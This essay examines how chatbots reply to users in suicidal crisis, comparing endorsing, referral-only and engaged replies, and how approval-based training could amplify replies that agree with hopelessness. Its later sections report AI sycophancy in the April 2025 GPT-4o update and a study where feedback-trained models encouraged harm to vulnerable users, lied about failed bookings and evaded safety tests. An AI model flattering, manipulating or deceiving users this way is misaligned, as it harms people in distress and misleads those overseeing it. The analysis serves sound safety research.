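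A newspaper can publish a story of recovery on any day, but if a chatbot offers one right after a user discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the user may feel that it is comparing them with someone who coped better. Thorn and colleagues warn against comparing a person's distress with other people's. They also suggest that people who post about their own experience include what stopped them from acting on their thoughts and who helped. A chatbot can apply this advice by asking what has helped the user get through before.

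Research on text-message counselling gives some support for gently bringing up the future. Stanford News' *Stanford research could improve counseling on crisis help lines* reports that texters tended to talk more about certain topics after counsellors raised them, and that successful counsellors adapted their messages to the person. Whiteside also wants chatbots to share accounts from people who have survived suicidal thoughts. These accounts would have to be real, since a language model can easily invent convincing ones.

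The advice to include sources of help carries over too, but in a conversation a good helper could do more than give a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that a referral to 988 is not a safety plan. The American psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed the best-known version of safety planning. In it, the person and a clinician write down warning signs, ways of coping, people who can offer support, and emergency contacts. They also agree on how to make the person's surroundings safer. The person can then follow the plan when it is hard to think clearly.

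Clinicians also distinguish a bare referral from a warm handoff, in which the helper puts the person directly in touch with the next source of care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which adolescents with depression and anxiety responded better to warm handoffs than to electronic referrals. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear a call will bring the police or lead to involuntary hospitalization. Unlike an editor printing a hotline number, a chatbot can ask what makes calling difficult and help the user find someone else to contact.

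### Validation and endorsement in clinical practice

The rule against presenting suicide as a solution is the hardest to apply in a private conversation. A journalist can leave the idea out of an article, but a chatbot's user may raise it herself, and the chatbot then has to respond without agreeing with her or scolding her.

Therapists face this problem daily, and dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) is designed to address it. Marsha Linehan, the American psychologist who developed DBT, combined accepting a person's experience with working to change it. Saltz and Leibowicz describe DBT as one of the most rigorously supported treatments for reducing suicide attempts and self-injury, particularly among people with borderline personality disorder, which involves difficulty regulating emotion. Patients learn to tolerate distress, manage emotions, handle relationships and stay in the present without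 judging it.

When treating self-injury, DBT therapists validate the need for relief without approving of the injury. They acknowledge that hurting oneself can bring relief, and then teach safer ways to get it.

Hopelessness is trickier because people often describe beliefs as feelings. "I feel like a burden" sounds like an emotion, which nobody else can dispute, but it also contains a possibly false claim about what other people think. A chatbot trained to validate every sentence that begins with "I feel" will agree with many such claims.

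Agreeing with someone that they are a burden is especially dangerous. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, which Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, the desire for suicide can arise when people believe they are a burden and also feel that they do not belong. A reply that accepts the first belief therefore reinforces part of what may be driving the crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that a clinician might acknowledge the feeling and ask, "can we look at the evidence for that together?" This invites the person to examine the belief, and "together" makes the question feel less like a contradiction.

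Order matters here too, because if the chatbot challenges the belief before acknowledging the pain, the user may reasonably think it has not understood. If it acknowledges the pain in message after message but never challenges the belief, she may think it agrees with her.

### Three replies to one message

Suppose the woman in the opening example writes: "My marriage is over. I've been a burden on everyone for years, and nothing is going to get better." She has not mentioned suicide.

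A reply that endorses her view might read: "After losing your marriage, anyone would feel this way. You know your own life better than anybody else does, and I think you're right that it won't improve." The tone is warm, but the reply treats her prediction that her life won't improve as a known fact.

A referral-only reply might read: "I'm sorry you're feeling this way. I can't help with this, but you can call or text 988 at any time."

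A reply that is both engaged and safe might read: "I'm so sorry. The end of a marriage can hurt this much. Are you having thoughts of suicide? If you might act on them soon, please call 988 or 911 now. It sounds like you feel certain that nothing will change, but pain can make the future look more settled than it is. I'm an AI, and I'd like you to have a person with you too. Who could you contact tonight? If it's hard to know what to say, I can help you write the message."

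| Rule | Endorsing reply | Referral-only reply | Engaged safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold method details | Met | Met | Met |
| Do not endorse hopelessness | Broken | Met, but only by silence | Met |
| Do not reduce distress to one cause | Broken | Met, but only by silence | Met |
| Point towards coping or recovery | Broken | Missing | Partly met |
| Give a source of help | Missing | Met, with a number only | Met, with help to use it |
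| Acknowledge the feeling | Met, but mixed with agreement | Barely met | Met |
| Ask directly about suicide | Missing | Missing | Met |

All three replies follow the rule on methods. The referral-only reply also breaks none of the prohibitions, so a developer who used the media rules as a checklist could easily approve it. Its weaknesses are mainly in the rows on acknowledging the feeling and asking about suicide, which come from conversation practice.

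The marks show only how well each reply fits the guidance, not how users would fare. The engaged reply is also flawed, because it gives someone in distress a lot to take in. A counsellor would probably spread it over several messages, starting with the acknowledgement and the question.

The next step depends on her answer. Whiteside recommends first judging how urgent the danger is. If the woman might act today, the chatbot should focus on the next ten minutes and on connecting her with 988. If her thoughts come and go, there is more time to start a safety plan and decide whom to involve. If she says she is not suicidal, the conversation should continue because she is still lonely and in pain.

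### What prevention organisations ask of AI companies

Prevention organisations agree on the most basic points. In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, the Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, demands that chatbots never provide information about methods, even in role play or hypothetical scenarios. It also asks for warm handoffs, reminders that the chatbot is a machine, and safeguards that hold up in long conversations. The International Association for Suicide Prevention made a broader appeal with Orygen and two other organisations in *Global Health Leaders Call for Suicide Prevention to be Embedded in AI* (2026).

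Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026) addresses most of its demands to the British government and to Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act. Samaritans wants the act to cover every chatbot explicitly. The charity notes that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in December 2025 that the act did not cover some chatbots. It also says some people turn to chatbots because of long waits for mental health care, a problem AI companies cannot fix by changing their chatbots' replies.

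Both charities oppose giving emotionally responsive companion chatbots to under-18s. For users of any age, they would allow simulated relationships only for practising skills such as communication, not for friendship, romance or therapy. Their wording is almost identical, so they may not have reached these positions independently. But the Jed Foundation also wants chatbots to guide young people through safety planning and offer coping support based on DBT. The letter does not define the boundary between coping support and simulated therapy, so developers would have to decide where it lies.

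The organisations differ more over when a chatbot should withdraw. The Jed Foundation wants systems to reset or pause in high-risk situations and late at night, although it also condemns systems that abandon users. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis may be harmful. Samaritans is concerned instead about the sudden removal of a chatbot that people have become attached to. A pause that connects the user to a counsellor could satisfy all of them, whereas simply locking the user out at night would not.

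Guidance also differs on when to call emergency services. Thorn and colleagues tell young people to call them when someone is in immediate danger, even if the person refuses help. Lived-experience advisers to UMass Chan Medical School's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support* (2026) say that nobody should send police or an ambulance on an AI's judgement, because AI cannot accurately assess acute risk. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a friend who knows the person has more information than a program reading text. But the advisers' position would leave a chatbot unable to get help to a user who is in immediate danger and refuses to call anyone.

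Follow-up messages raise a problem directly related to user approval. The Jed Foundation wants chatbots to check on a young person 24 to 72 hours after a crisis. The check-in is modelled on "caring contacts", brief supportive messages that the foundation says have reduced suicide attempts. The UMass Chan advisers warn against daily reminders to use an AI tool, which can make people rely on it instead of other people. A single check-in is less intrusive than daily reminders, but it also brings users back. A company that counts return visits as a success could have trouble telling whether its follow-up messages support users or just promote the product.

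Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, a follow-up to the primer by Saltz and Leibowicz, lists validation without sycophancy among the problems companies have yet to solve. It also asks how to design a handoff for people who would rather keep talking to the AI.

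## What people in suicidal crisis approve of, and why

The woman in the opening example might well prefer the reply that agrees with her, but this is a guess. To test it directly, researchers would have to show suicidal people a safe reply and one that agrees with them, and record which they rated higher. An ethics committee would have good reason to object, since some participants would read that their hopelessness was justified. The closest studies measure things such as which descriptions of themselves depressed people choose to read, or how satisfied people were with a chatbot they turned to in a crisis. None compares suicidal users' ratings of safe and unsafe replies.

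### Self-verification

According to self-verification theory, which the psychologist William Swann developed in the 1980s, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if they think badly of themselves. A stable self-image makes the world feel predictable, and praise that contradicts it can be unsettling.

In 1992 Swann and colleagues tested the theory on college students with symptoms of depression. *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression* (Giesler, Josephs and Swann, 1996) reports that these students preferred partners who had rated them unfavourably. In one of the experiments, people with negative self-views received either favourable or unfavourable feedback. The favourable feedback pleased them and the unfavourable feedback upset them, but when the researchers offered more, they asked for the unfavourable kind.

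Critics objected that students with high scores on a questionnaire are not necessarily ill, and that people with clinical depression might want praise more. Giesler and colleagues therefore recruited 28 people whose major depression they confirmed in a structured interview, 25 people with low self-esteem but no depression, and 20 with high self-esteem. They told each participant that two graduate students were writing personality profiles of them, and that there was time to read only one. Everyone then saw the same two summaries, supposedly of their own profiles. One described a happy, self-confident person and the other an unhappy, unconfident one.

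Most depressed participants (82%) chose the unfavourable profile, compared with 64% of those with low self-esteem and 25% of those with high self-esteem. The depressed group still had some interest in the favourable profile, rating their wish to read it at 7.9 out of 11, against 9.9 for the unfavourable one. When asked which of five traits they most wanted to hear about, depressed participants tended to put their better traits first, though less consistently than the other groups did.

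The main objection to this research, made by Gregg (2009) in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, is that depressed people may choose criticism without wanting it. Someone who sincerely believes she is a failure will expect a flattering profile to be wrong and see little point in reading it. The 1996 results also fit this explanation. Depressed participants rated the unfavourable summary as more accurate, and once the researchers controlled for perceived accuracy, being in the depressed group no longer predicted how much a person wanted to read that summary.

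Under either explanation, a hopeless user may choose the endorsing reply, so a developer who collects ratings would see the same result. The explanations differ on what might persuade her to prefer another reply. If Gregg is right, she should welcome the engaged safe reply more than general reassurance, because it first acknowledges what is true, such as the end of her marriage, and so sounds better informed.

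Swann's later work also suggests that the preference for criticism has limits. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, combined studies that compared self-verification with the desire for praise. In 19 studies of the feedback people sought, self-verification had a slightly stronger effect, with a correlation of 0.25 against 0.22 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In 25 studies of how feedback made people feel, the desire for praise had a much stronger effect, at 0.29 against 0.13. The analysis gave self-verification theory only limited support, even though Swann originated the theory and had a stake in the result.

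A thumbs-up probably records how a reply felt, so these figures suggest that users would give it more often to kind replies than to replies that confirm a negative view of themselves. Deciding whether to confide in the same chatbot tomorrow is more like choosing an evaluator, where confirmation matters more. Measuring approval by retention could therefore favour replies that agree with a bleak self-image, even if measuring it by thumbs-up clicks did not.

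Kwang and Swann also found that people stop seeking negative feedback when they risk rejection. In a secure relationship, such as many marriages, they prefer to be seen as they see themselves. A chatbot that always answers poses little risk of rejection until it declines to continue. Lindo (2026), in *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, reviewed the records of 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, three of whom said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after chatbot replies they took as rejecting or invalidating. The sample is very small and the explanation is the patients' own, but these reports suggest that people with suicidal thoughts may be quick to notice rejection.

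In *Depression and the Adoption of Faux Depression Symptoms*, researchers told participants without a clinical diagnosis either that depressed people see colours fade when they gaze at them or that they see colours grow more intense. The paper reports that the more depressed participants were, the more they saw whichever change they had heard was typical. This fits the idea that people hold on to depression as part of who they are, but people who know they are low may simply expect to see what they have heard depressed people see.

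None of these experiments offered anything quite like an endorsing reply. The unfavourable profile was a stranger's cool assessment of the participant's character, whereas an endorsing reply is warm and typically agrees with a prediction about the future. It confirms the user's view while complimenting her judgement, so it might appeal to both motives at once. If so, it would be more attractive than the profile that 82% of depressed participants chose, but none of the studies included that combination.

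### Co-rumination

Friends can also make each other feel closer and worse at the same time. Rose (2002), in *Co–Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys*, introduced the term "co-rumination" for discussing problems at length and repeatedly, speculating about them and focusing on negative feelings. Rose surveyed 608 American schoolchildren in grades three to nine. As Calmes and Roberts (2008) summarise in *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships*, co-rumination helped explain why girls were both more distressed than boys and more satisfied with their friendships.

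A child who rated these conversations by how good the friendship felt would give high marks to a habit associated with distress, which resembles the conflict between approval and safety. But a questionnaire cannot show whether the habit or the distress came first. Children who are already unhappy have more problems to discuss, and they may look for friends who will discuss them.

Later studies followed young people over time, with mixed results. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* found that among pairs of friends with more depressive symptoms, support was associated with a relative increase in symptoms. Its authors suggest co-rumination may be the reason. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* presents co-rumination as partly protective for socially anxious adolescents. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination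 in Adolescents’ Social Networks* describes wide variation, with some adolescents gaining closer friendships and others becoming more depressed or anxious.

A chatbot could make the habit worse than a friend would, because a friend eventually needs to sleep or changes the subject, and may have problems of her own to talk about, while a chatbot can continue for as long as the user types. Many chatbots also end their replies with another question. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 Americans who regularly used chatbots for emotional support, and diary entries described sessions of up to four hours. One participant said the chatbot had encouraged her to dissect every situation when she could have moved on sooner. Another said the chatbot's continued questions made her spiral, and that talking to her therapist later resolved the matter.

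These two users noticed the problem themselves, so long sessions do not always reflect approval. A company that measured only conversation length could have counted their conversations as successes.

### Narrowed thinking and fear of disclosure

Clinicians have long observed that thinking narrows in a suicidal crisis. Edwin Shneidman, an American psychologist who helped to found the first suicide prevention centre, called this constriction. The person loses sight of possibilities that would be obvious on another day, and the future looks fixed. They might then find a reply realistic if it agrees that nothing can change, and naive if it mentions other possibilities.

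Experiments on limited attention suggest the opposite. *The self and identity negotiation* (Swann, 2005) describes a study in which participants chose between someone who had judged them favourably and someone who had judged them unfavourably. Among those who had to choose in a hurry or while rehearsing a phone number, even people with negative self-views preferred the favourable judge. People with negative self-views chose the unfavourable judge only when they had the mental resources to compare each judgement with their view of themselves.

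A person in crisis who has little attention to spare might therefore respond to simple kindness. But rehearsing a phone number for a minute is very different from despair, and someone who has gone over the same thoughts for days has had plenty of time to compare a reply with her view of herself. Narrowed thinking could plausibly explain why the woman would prefer the endorsing reply, but the experimental support is weak.

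There is better evidence for fear of what other people will do, at least as a reason to use a chatbot. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 adults about turning to AI in a mental health crisis; 33% said they were afraid that people would judge them, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. One respondent wanted to talk to "something that doesn't have to hold a burden." Some were in conflict with the person they would normally have confided in, such as a partner.

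Others fear losing control over what happens next. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), an essay by the clinical social worker Stacey Freedenthal, describes a reader whose partner had died by suicide and who valued being able to tell ChatGPT she was suicidal without anyone calling the police. Another reader wrote that his family had called the police on him after he confided in them.

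This fear could lead users to rate a safe reply lower. Asking directly about suicide may feel like the start of an official procedure, and suggesting a call to a relative or crisis line sends the user towards the people she was avoiding. The fear is also partly realistic. Freedenthal notes that OpenAI has said it will notify parents or the authorities when a minor reveals suicidal thoughts, and Vecchione and colleagues point out that chatbot conversations don't have the legal confidentiality of clinical care. A chatbot could reduce the fear without agreeing with the user's hopelessness, by explaining accurately what will happen after a disclosure.

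### Satisfaction among people who used AI in a crisis

Ajmani and colleagues provide the most relevant figures on approval. They recruited adults through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an American charity, in May and June 2025, and paid each $50 to complete a survey. Respondents chose their most memorable experience of using AI in a crisis and answered questions about what led to it, what they asked for and what they did afterwards. About two-thirds had used ChatGPT.

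Of the 53 respondents, 42 (79.2%) were somewhat or extremely satisfied with the chatbot, and the average rating was 4.11 out of 5. More than half (52.8%) had never tried a helpline, so they could not compare the chatbot with a crisis counsellor. Some may have been comparing it with having nobody to talk to.

Only four respondents said they had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal. Many of the others described conflict with someone close to them, a worsening mental health condition or feeling generally overwhelmed. The 79.2% satisfaction figure combines all these people and could have been the same even if all four had been dissatisfied, so it provides very little information about users in suicidal crisis.

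Recruitment for the survey also favoured satisfied users. Respondents had to have used AI in a crisis and be willing to spend about 45 minutes describing the experience. People who gave up on a chatbot after one bad reply would have had less to describe, and the survey could not include anyone who had died. The researchers describe their respondents as people who see chatbots as a valuable part of their mental health care.

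The survey did not collect transcripts, to protect respondents' privacy, so it is unknown whether the satisfied users received safe replies, endorsing ones or a mixture. The 79.2% figure shows that people in distress often like talking to a chatbot. They may prefer unsafe replies, but the figure does not show that.

### The pull of agreement

Vecchione and colleagues followed their participants over six months through interviews, diaries and focus groups, though only some took part in every stage. Several called their chatbot a "yes-man", and many had written standing instructions telling it not to flatter them. Maintaining these instructions took effort because the chatbot tended to go back to agreeing.

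People who recognised the flattery still found it appealing. One woman said it made her nervous that she could easily have been drawn in had she been in a worse state. If she is right about herself, users may find a chatbot's agreement hardest to resist when it is most dangerous. The study cannot confirm this, because it did not specifically recruit suicidal people and everyone in it already used a chatbot at least once a week.

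Online forums are an older example of people valuing support that may harm them. On some, members treat suicide as an acceptable choice and discourage one another from arguing against it. Baker and Fortune (2008), in *Understanding Self-Harm and Suicide Websites*, interviewed ten young adults by email about their use of sites on these subjects. The participants said they found empathy, a community and a way of coping. Much of what they valued was being with people who understood and did not panic.

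Dunlop, More and Romer (2011), in *Where do youth learn about suicides on the Internet*, surveyed 719 Americans aged 14 to 24 twice, a year apart. Suicidal ideation increased among those who had come across suicide stories on discussion forums, but not among those who had seen them on social networking sites. Young people whose thoughts were already getting worse may have sought out the forums, so the forums may not have caused the increase. Neither study separated forums that approve of suicide from those that offer mutual support.

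People who return to such a forum may approve of the understanding they find there, the agreement, or both. A forum usually offers both, as does an endorsing reply. The engaged safe reply is meant to offer understanding without agreement, so its success with users depends partly on how much of the appeal came from being understood.

### Users who approve of being challenged or helped

Some of the same research contradicts the premise that distressed users favour unsafe replies. In Vecchione's study, several people asked their chatbots for pushback or for both sides of an issue. One wished her chatbot would fight with her more, because not all her ideas were brilliant.

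The largest group of Ajmani's respondents, 44%, used the chatbot to vent, but 19% asked for practical advice, such as how to get through daily tasks or word a difficult message. Afterwards, 60% did something crisis specialists would encourage. They tried a coping skill the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to someone they knew (18%). One person described the chatbot as a bridge that helped her get through the night until she could call her therapist.

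None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline, even though some chatbots had repeatedly suggested it. At least one person found the suggestions frustrating. These users seem to have accepted human help more readily from someone they knew or had chosen. The survey had no comparison group, so some might have called a friend or therapist without the chatbot.

Other people say a chatbot kept them alive. The most detailed account in Freedenthal's essay comes from an anonymous software engineer who endured intense suicidal thoughts by trying to get through three minutes at a time. She told ChatGPT that she had decided to end her life and explained why. It disputed her reasons one by one, using things she had told it in earlier conversations, and told her plainly that she was not a failure.

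This reply contradicted her when she was surest of her conclusion, and she credited it with saving her life. It may have worked because the chatbot had enough information about her to disagree convincingly, which would fit Gregg's account of why depressed people reject ordinary praise. One success does not show that blunt contradiction is safe for everyone, and another user might have felt that the chatbot was dismissing her pain.

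Slightly broader evidence suggests that such experiences are not unique. Freedenthal cites a study in which 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. Another survey covered almost 250 people with a mental health diagnosis who had confided in a general chatbot. Two-thirds said it had improved their wellbeing, 2.9% said it had not, and the rest were unsure or found the question complicated.

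These accounts cannot establish how many lives chatbots save. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so some who credit a chatbot with saving them would have survived without it. Others whom a chatbot harmed may have died and so cannot report it. Freedenthal also mentions a viral story about ChatGPT rescuing someone from a heart attack, which turned out to be a hoax written by ChatGPT. She still believes the people she has spoken to. Their accounts are good evidence of what some suicidal users value, but not of what kept them alive.

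### Ambivalence and later judgement

Suicidal people often want to live and to die at the same time, which clinicians call ambivalence. A clinician whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed described people as "simultaneously contemplating suicide while contemplating getting help." Someone who writes to a chatbot about wanting to die may be looking for agreement, a reason to wait, or both.

A rating can capture only part of this. If the woman marks the endorsing reply as better, her rating trains the reward model to favor agreement, even though part of her wrote to the chatbot hoping to be talked out of her conclusion. She might choose differently an hour later, after a friend has called back. The students in Swann's 1992 experiment showed a milder version of this conflict when they asked for the kind of feedback that had just made people similar to them miserable.

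Follow-up studies show that a suicidal crisis is usually a poor guide to what a person will do over the rest of their life. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002), in *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm*, reviewed 90 studies of people treated in hospital after self-harm. In the studies that followed patients for more than nine years, about 7% had died by suicide. The great majority had not, though the rate is far higher than in the general population and a strong reason to offer continuing care. The figure covers all self-harm, including by people who had not intended to die.

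People who survive a suicide attempt are not always glad to have survived. *Suicide Attempters' Reaction to Survival* (Henriques, Wenzel and colleagues, 2005) examined how people in hospital after an attempt felt about being alive. Some were glad, some had mixed feelings, and some still wished they had died. Those in the last group were about two and a half times as likely as the rest to die by suicide in later years. People's later judgements also vary, and can change again with treatment or new circumstances.

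Neither study asked survivors what they thought of the advice they had received during the crisis. Many who are now glad to be alive would probably object to a reply that had encouraged their hopelessness, but this is an inference. Most of Ajmani's respondents still approved of the chatbot when they looked back, so approval can outlast a crisis, at least among people who volunteer to describe one.

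A company could learn more by asking users to rate the same conversation again several weeks later. It would need their consent in advance, because an unexpected reminder could bring back the distress. It would still hear only from people who were alive and willing to answer. If the second ratings were consistently lower for endorsing replies, developers would have evidence that the first ratings were unsuitable for training.

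## How approval signals can train a model towards unsafe replies

Some people in a suicidal crisis may prefer the endorsing reply because it matches how they already see themselves. Two formulas from preference-training theory show how much their ratings could change a chatbot's replies, and why a company's average figures might not reveal the change.

### From ratings to a trained chatbot

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, a way of turning pairwise choices into scores that dates from 1952:

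P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

A and B are two replies to the same message, and r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives them. The probability that a rater prefers A is P = σ(r_A − r_B), so it depends only on the gap between the scores. Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where e is about 2.718. It converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two points.

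The formula can also be solved for the gap. If raters prefer A with probability P, the gap that fits their choices is ln(P/(1 − P)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

Developers then train the chatbot to earn higher scores without moving too far from where it started. The ideal result of that training is:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

x is the user's message and y is a possible reply. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives this reply before the training, π(y|x) is the probability afterwards, and r(x, y) is the reply's score. "Exp" means e raised to the power in brackets. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled so that the probabilities of all replies add up to 1. Developers choose β, a positive number. When β is small, the replies' probabilities after training depend mostly on the scores, and raising β keeps them closer to their original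 values.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose many users tell a chatbot that nothing is ever going to get better. One in ten is in a suicidal crisis, and the others are having a bad week. Each user sees an endorsing reply and an engaged safe reply in their own conversation and picks one. Users in crisis pick the endorsing reply 70% of the time, and the others pick it 20% of the time.

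Across all users, the endorsing reply wins 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25% of the comparisons. The company would see users reject the endorsing reply by three to one. If its reward model could not distinguish the two groups, it would learn a reward gap of ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10, and training would make the endorsing reply rarer for everyone.

But a reward model scores a reply based on the whole conversation, and users in crisis may write differently, for example by mentioning being a burden or wishing to be dead. If these cues separate the groups, the reward model learns to score the endorsing reply ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than the other reply for users in crisis, and 1.39 lower for other users.

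Suppose the chatbot gives the endorsing reply 5% of the time before training, so its odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. At β = 0.5, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.85/0.5), about 5.4, for users in crisis. The new odds are 0.29, which means the chatbot gives these users the endorsing reply 22% of the time. At β = 0.2, the multiplier is about 69 and the chatbot gives them that reply 78% of the time.

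| Users | Score gap | Share before training | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis, if the reward model picks up the cues | +0.85 | 5% | 22% | 78% |
| Not in crisis, if the reward model picks up the cues | −1.39 | 5% | 0.3% | Under 0.01% |
| Everyone, if it does not | −1.10 | 5% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

At β = 0.5, the endorsing reply becomes four times as common for users in crisis, but its rate across all users falls from 5% to 2.5%, so a company that checked only the overall rate would see an improvement.

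The result depends most on the 70% figure, which nobody has measured. If users in crisis preferred the endorsing reply only 55% of the time, its share would rise to 7% or 13% instead of 22% or 78%. If they preferred it less than 50% of the time, training would make it rarer.

The result also depends on who rates the crisis conversations. Suppose paid raters also judged some of them and picked the endorsing reply 20% of the time. If they supplied 40% of those comparisons, the two replies would be picked equally often overall, and with any larger share the safe reply would be picked more often. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes a message also rates the replies, because that person may share the misconception in the message.

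Training can only multiply how often a chatbot already gives a reply. Shapira and colleagues, who write the second formula with 1/β in place of β, prove that the change shrinks towards zero as a reply's starting share approaches zero. In the example, a chatbot that began by endorsing hopelessness 0.1% of the time would end at 0.5% or 6.5%. Careful training at an earlier stage would therefore leave far fewer unsafe replies for approval to amplify.

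The example also assumes that approval is the only reward, that there are only two possible replies, and that training reaches its ideal result. In practice, developers also reward safety, and a penalty larger than 0.85 on the endorsing reply would reverse the outcome for users in crisis. A real chatbot can also produce thousands of replies, and one that comforted the user without agreeing might get more approval than either of these two.

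### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat ratings as a fair sample of what users think. If users in crisis tended to click thumbs-up when they liked a reply and close the window when they didn't, the reward model would overestimate how much the group liked the reply, because the gap depends on the proportion of clickers who approve, not on how many users click.

Approval data also lacks later ratings from people who never come back, whether they died after a conversation or felt better, called a friend and no longer needed the chatbot. A company that measures retention would count both as lost users, although the first outcome is the worst possible and the second is what a safe reply is meant to achieve.

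Comparing two replies also cannot measure effects that build up over weeks. Vecchione and colleagues found that most of their participants had first used the chatbot for practical tasks and gradually began confiding in it. One could not remember how this began, and noticed it only when a conversation became upsetting. Many kept using the chatbot despite worrying about dependence and one-sided validation, often because they could not afford therapy or did not want to tire their friends. Their continued use partly reflected this lack of alternatives, but it would look like approval in a company's data.

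### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

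According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Of these behaviours, reinforcing negative emotions comes closest to endorsing hopelessness.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, published on 2 May, said that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy,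 and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

This fits the second formula if r is a weighted mixture of several rewards. Adding an approval reward reduces the relative weight of the others, so a reply that used to score badly overall can now score well even though nobody has removed a safeguard.

Approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the tests OpenAI required before a launch did not include one for sycophancy, and its other tests of behaviour looked good. It released the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision. Its routine safety checks included questions about suicide but did not stop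 the launch.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in the blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data in training at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The episode is good evidence that training changes in a single update can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic, and that the company may not see the problem in users' ratings. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward in particular was responsible, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither post compares the update with a version trained without that reward. The posts also don't report how the model answered, during those few days, people who were thinking about suicide.

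### Training on simulated users

A few months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had isolated the effect of user feedback by simulating the users. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, the chatbot answered simulated users, a second model gave the answers positive or negative feedback, and a training algorithm made the answers with positive feedback more likely.

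In one setting, users talked to the chatbot about their problems as they would to a therapist. They expressed a strong wish to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs or act violently, and approved of replies that supported it. The chatbot's answers were almost entirely unproblematic before training, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the harmful behaviour.

The researchers then made most of the simulated users reward good advice and only a minority reward encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the trained chatbot encouraged them and gave everyone else good advice. It identified them from background details implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the result held when the researchers used other details. The invented example shows the same pattern with a much larger minority.

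Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem when 2% of users rewarded harm, as the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in that setting. In a ticket-booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned the subtler tactic of talking users out of booking.

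The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning nearly always justified encouraging harm by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A developer checking this reasoning for signs of unsafe replies could easily find it reassuring.

The study shows that a model can learn harmful behaviour from feedback that rewards it, but not how many real people give such feedback, because the researchers wrote the vulnerable users to behave that way. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the team trained on conversations of up to ten steps, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and developers now have more elaborate safety training methods than those in the study.

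### Do real users rate agreement higher?

Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set, three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

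Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They were also 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot in the two experiments for which the researchers report percentages. But the sycophantic replies left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Whether a reply sounded warm or machine-like had no significant effect on its quality rating, which suggests that people responded to agreement more than to friendliness.

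However, the live chat in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared two opposite approaches. One chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. An engaged safe reply neither approves of the user nor condemns her, so the preference for approval over condemnation may be weak evidence of how users would respond to such a reply.

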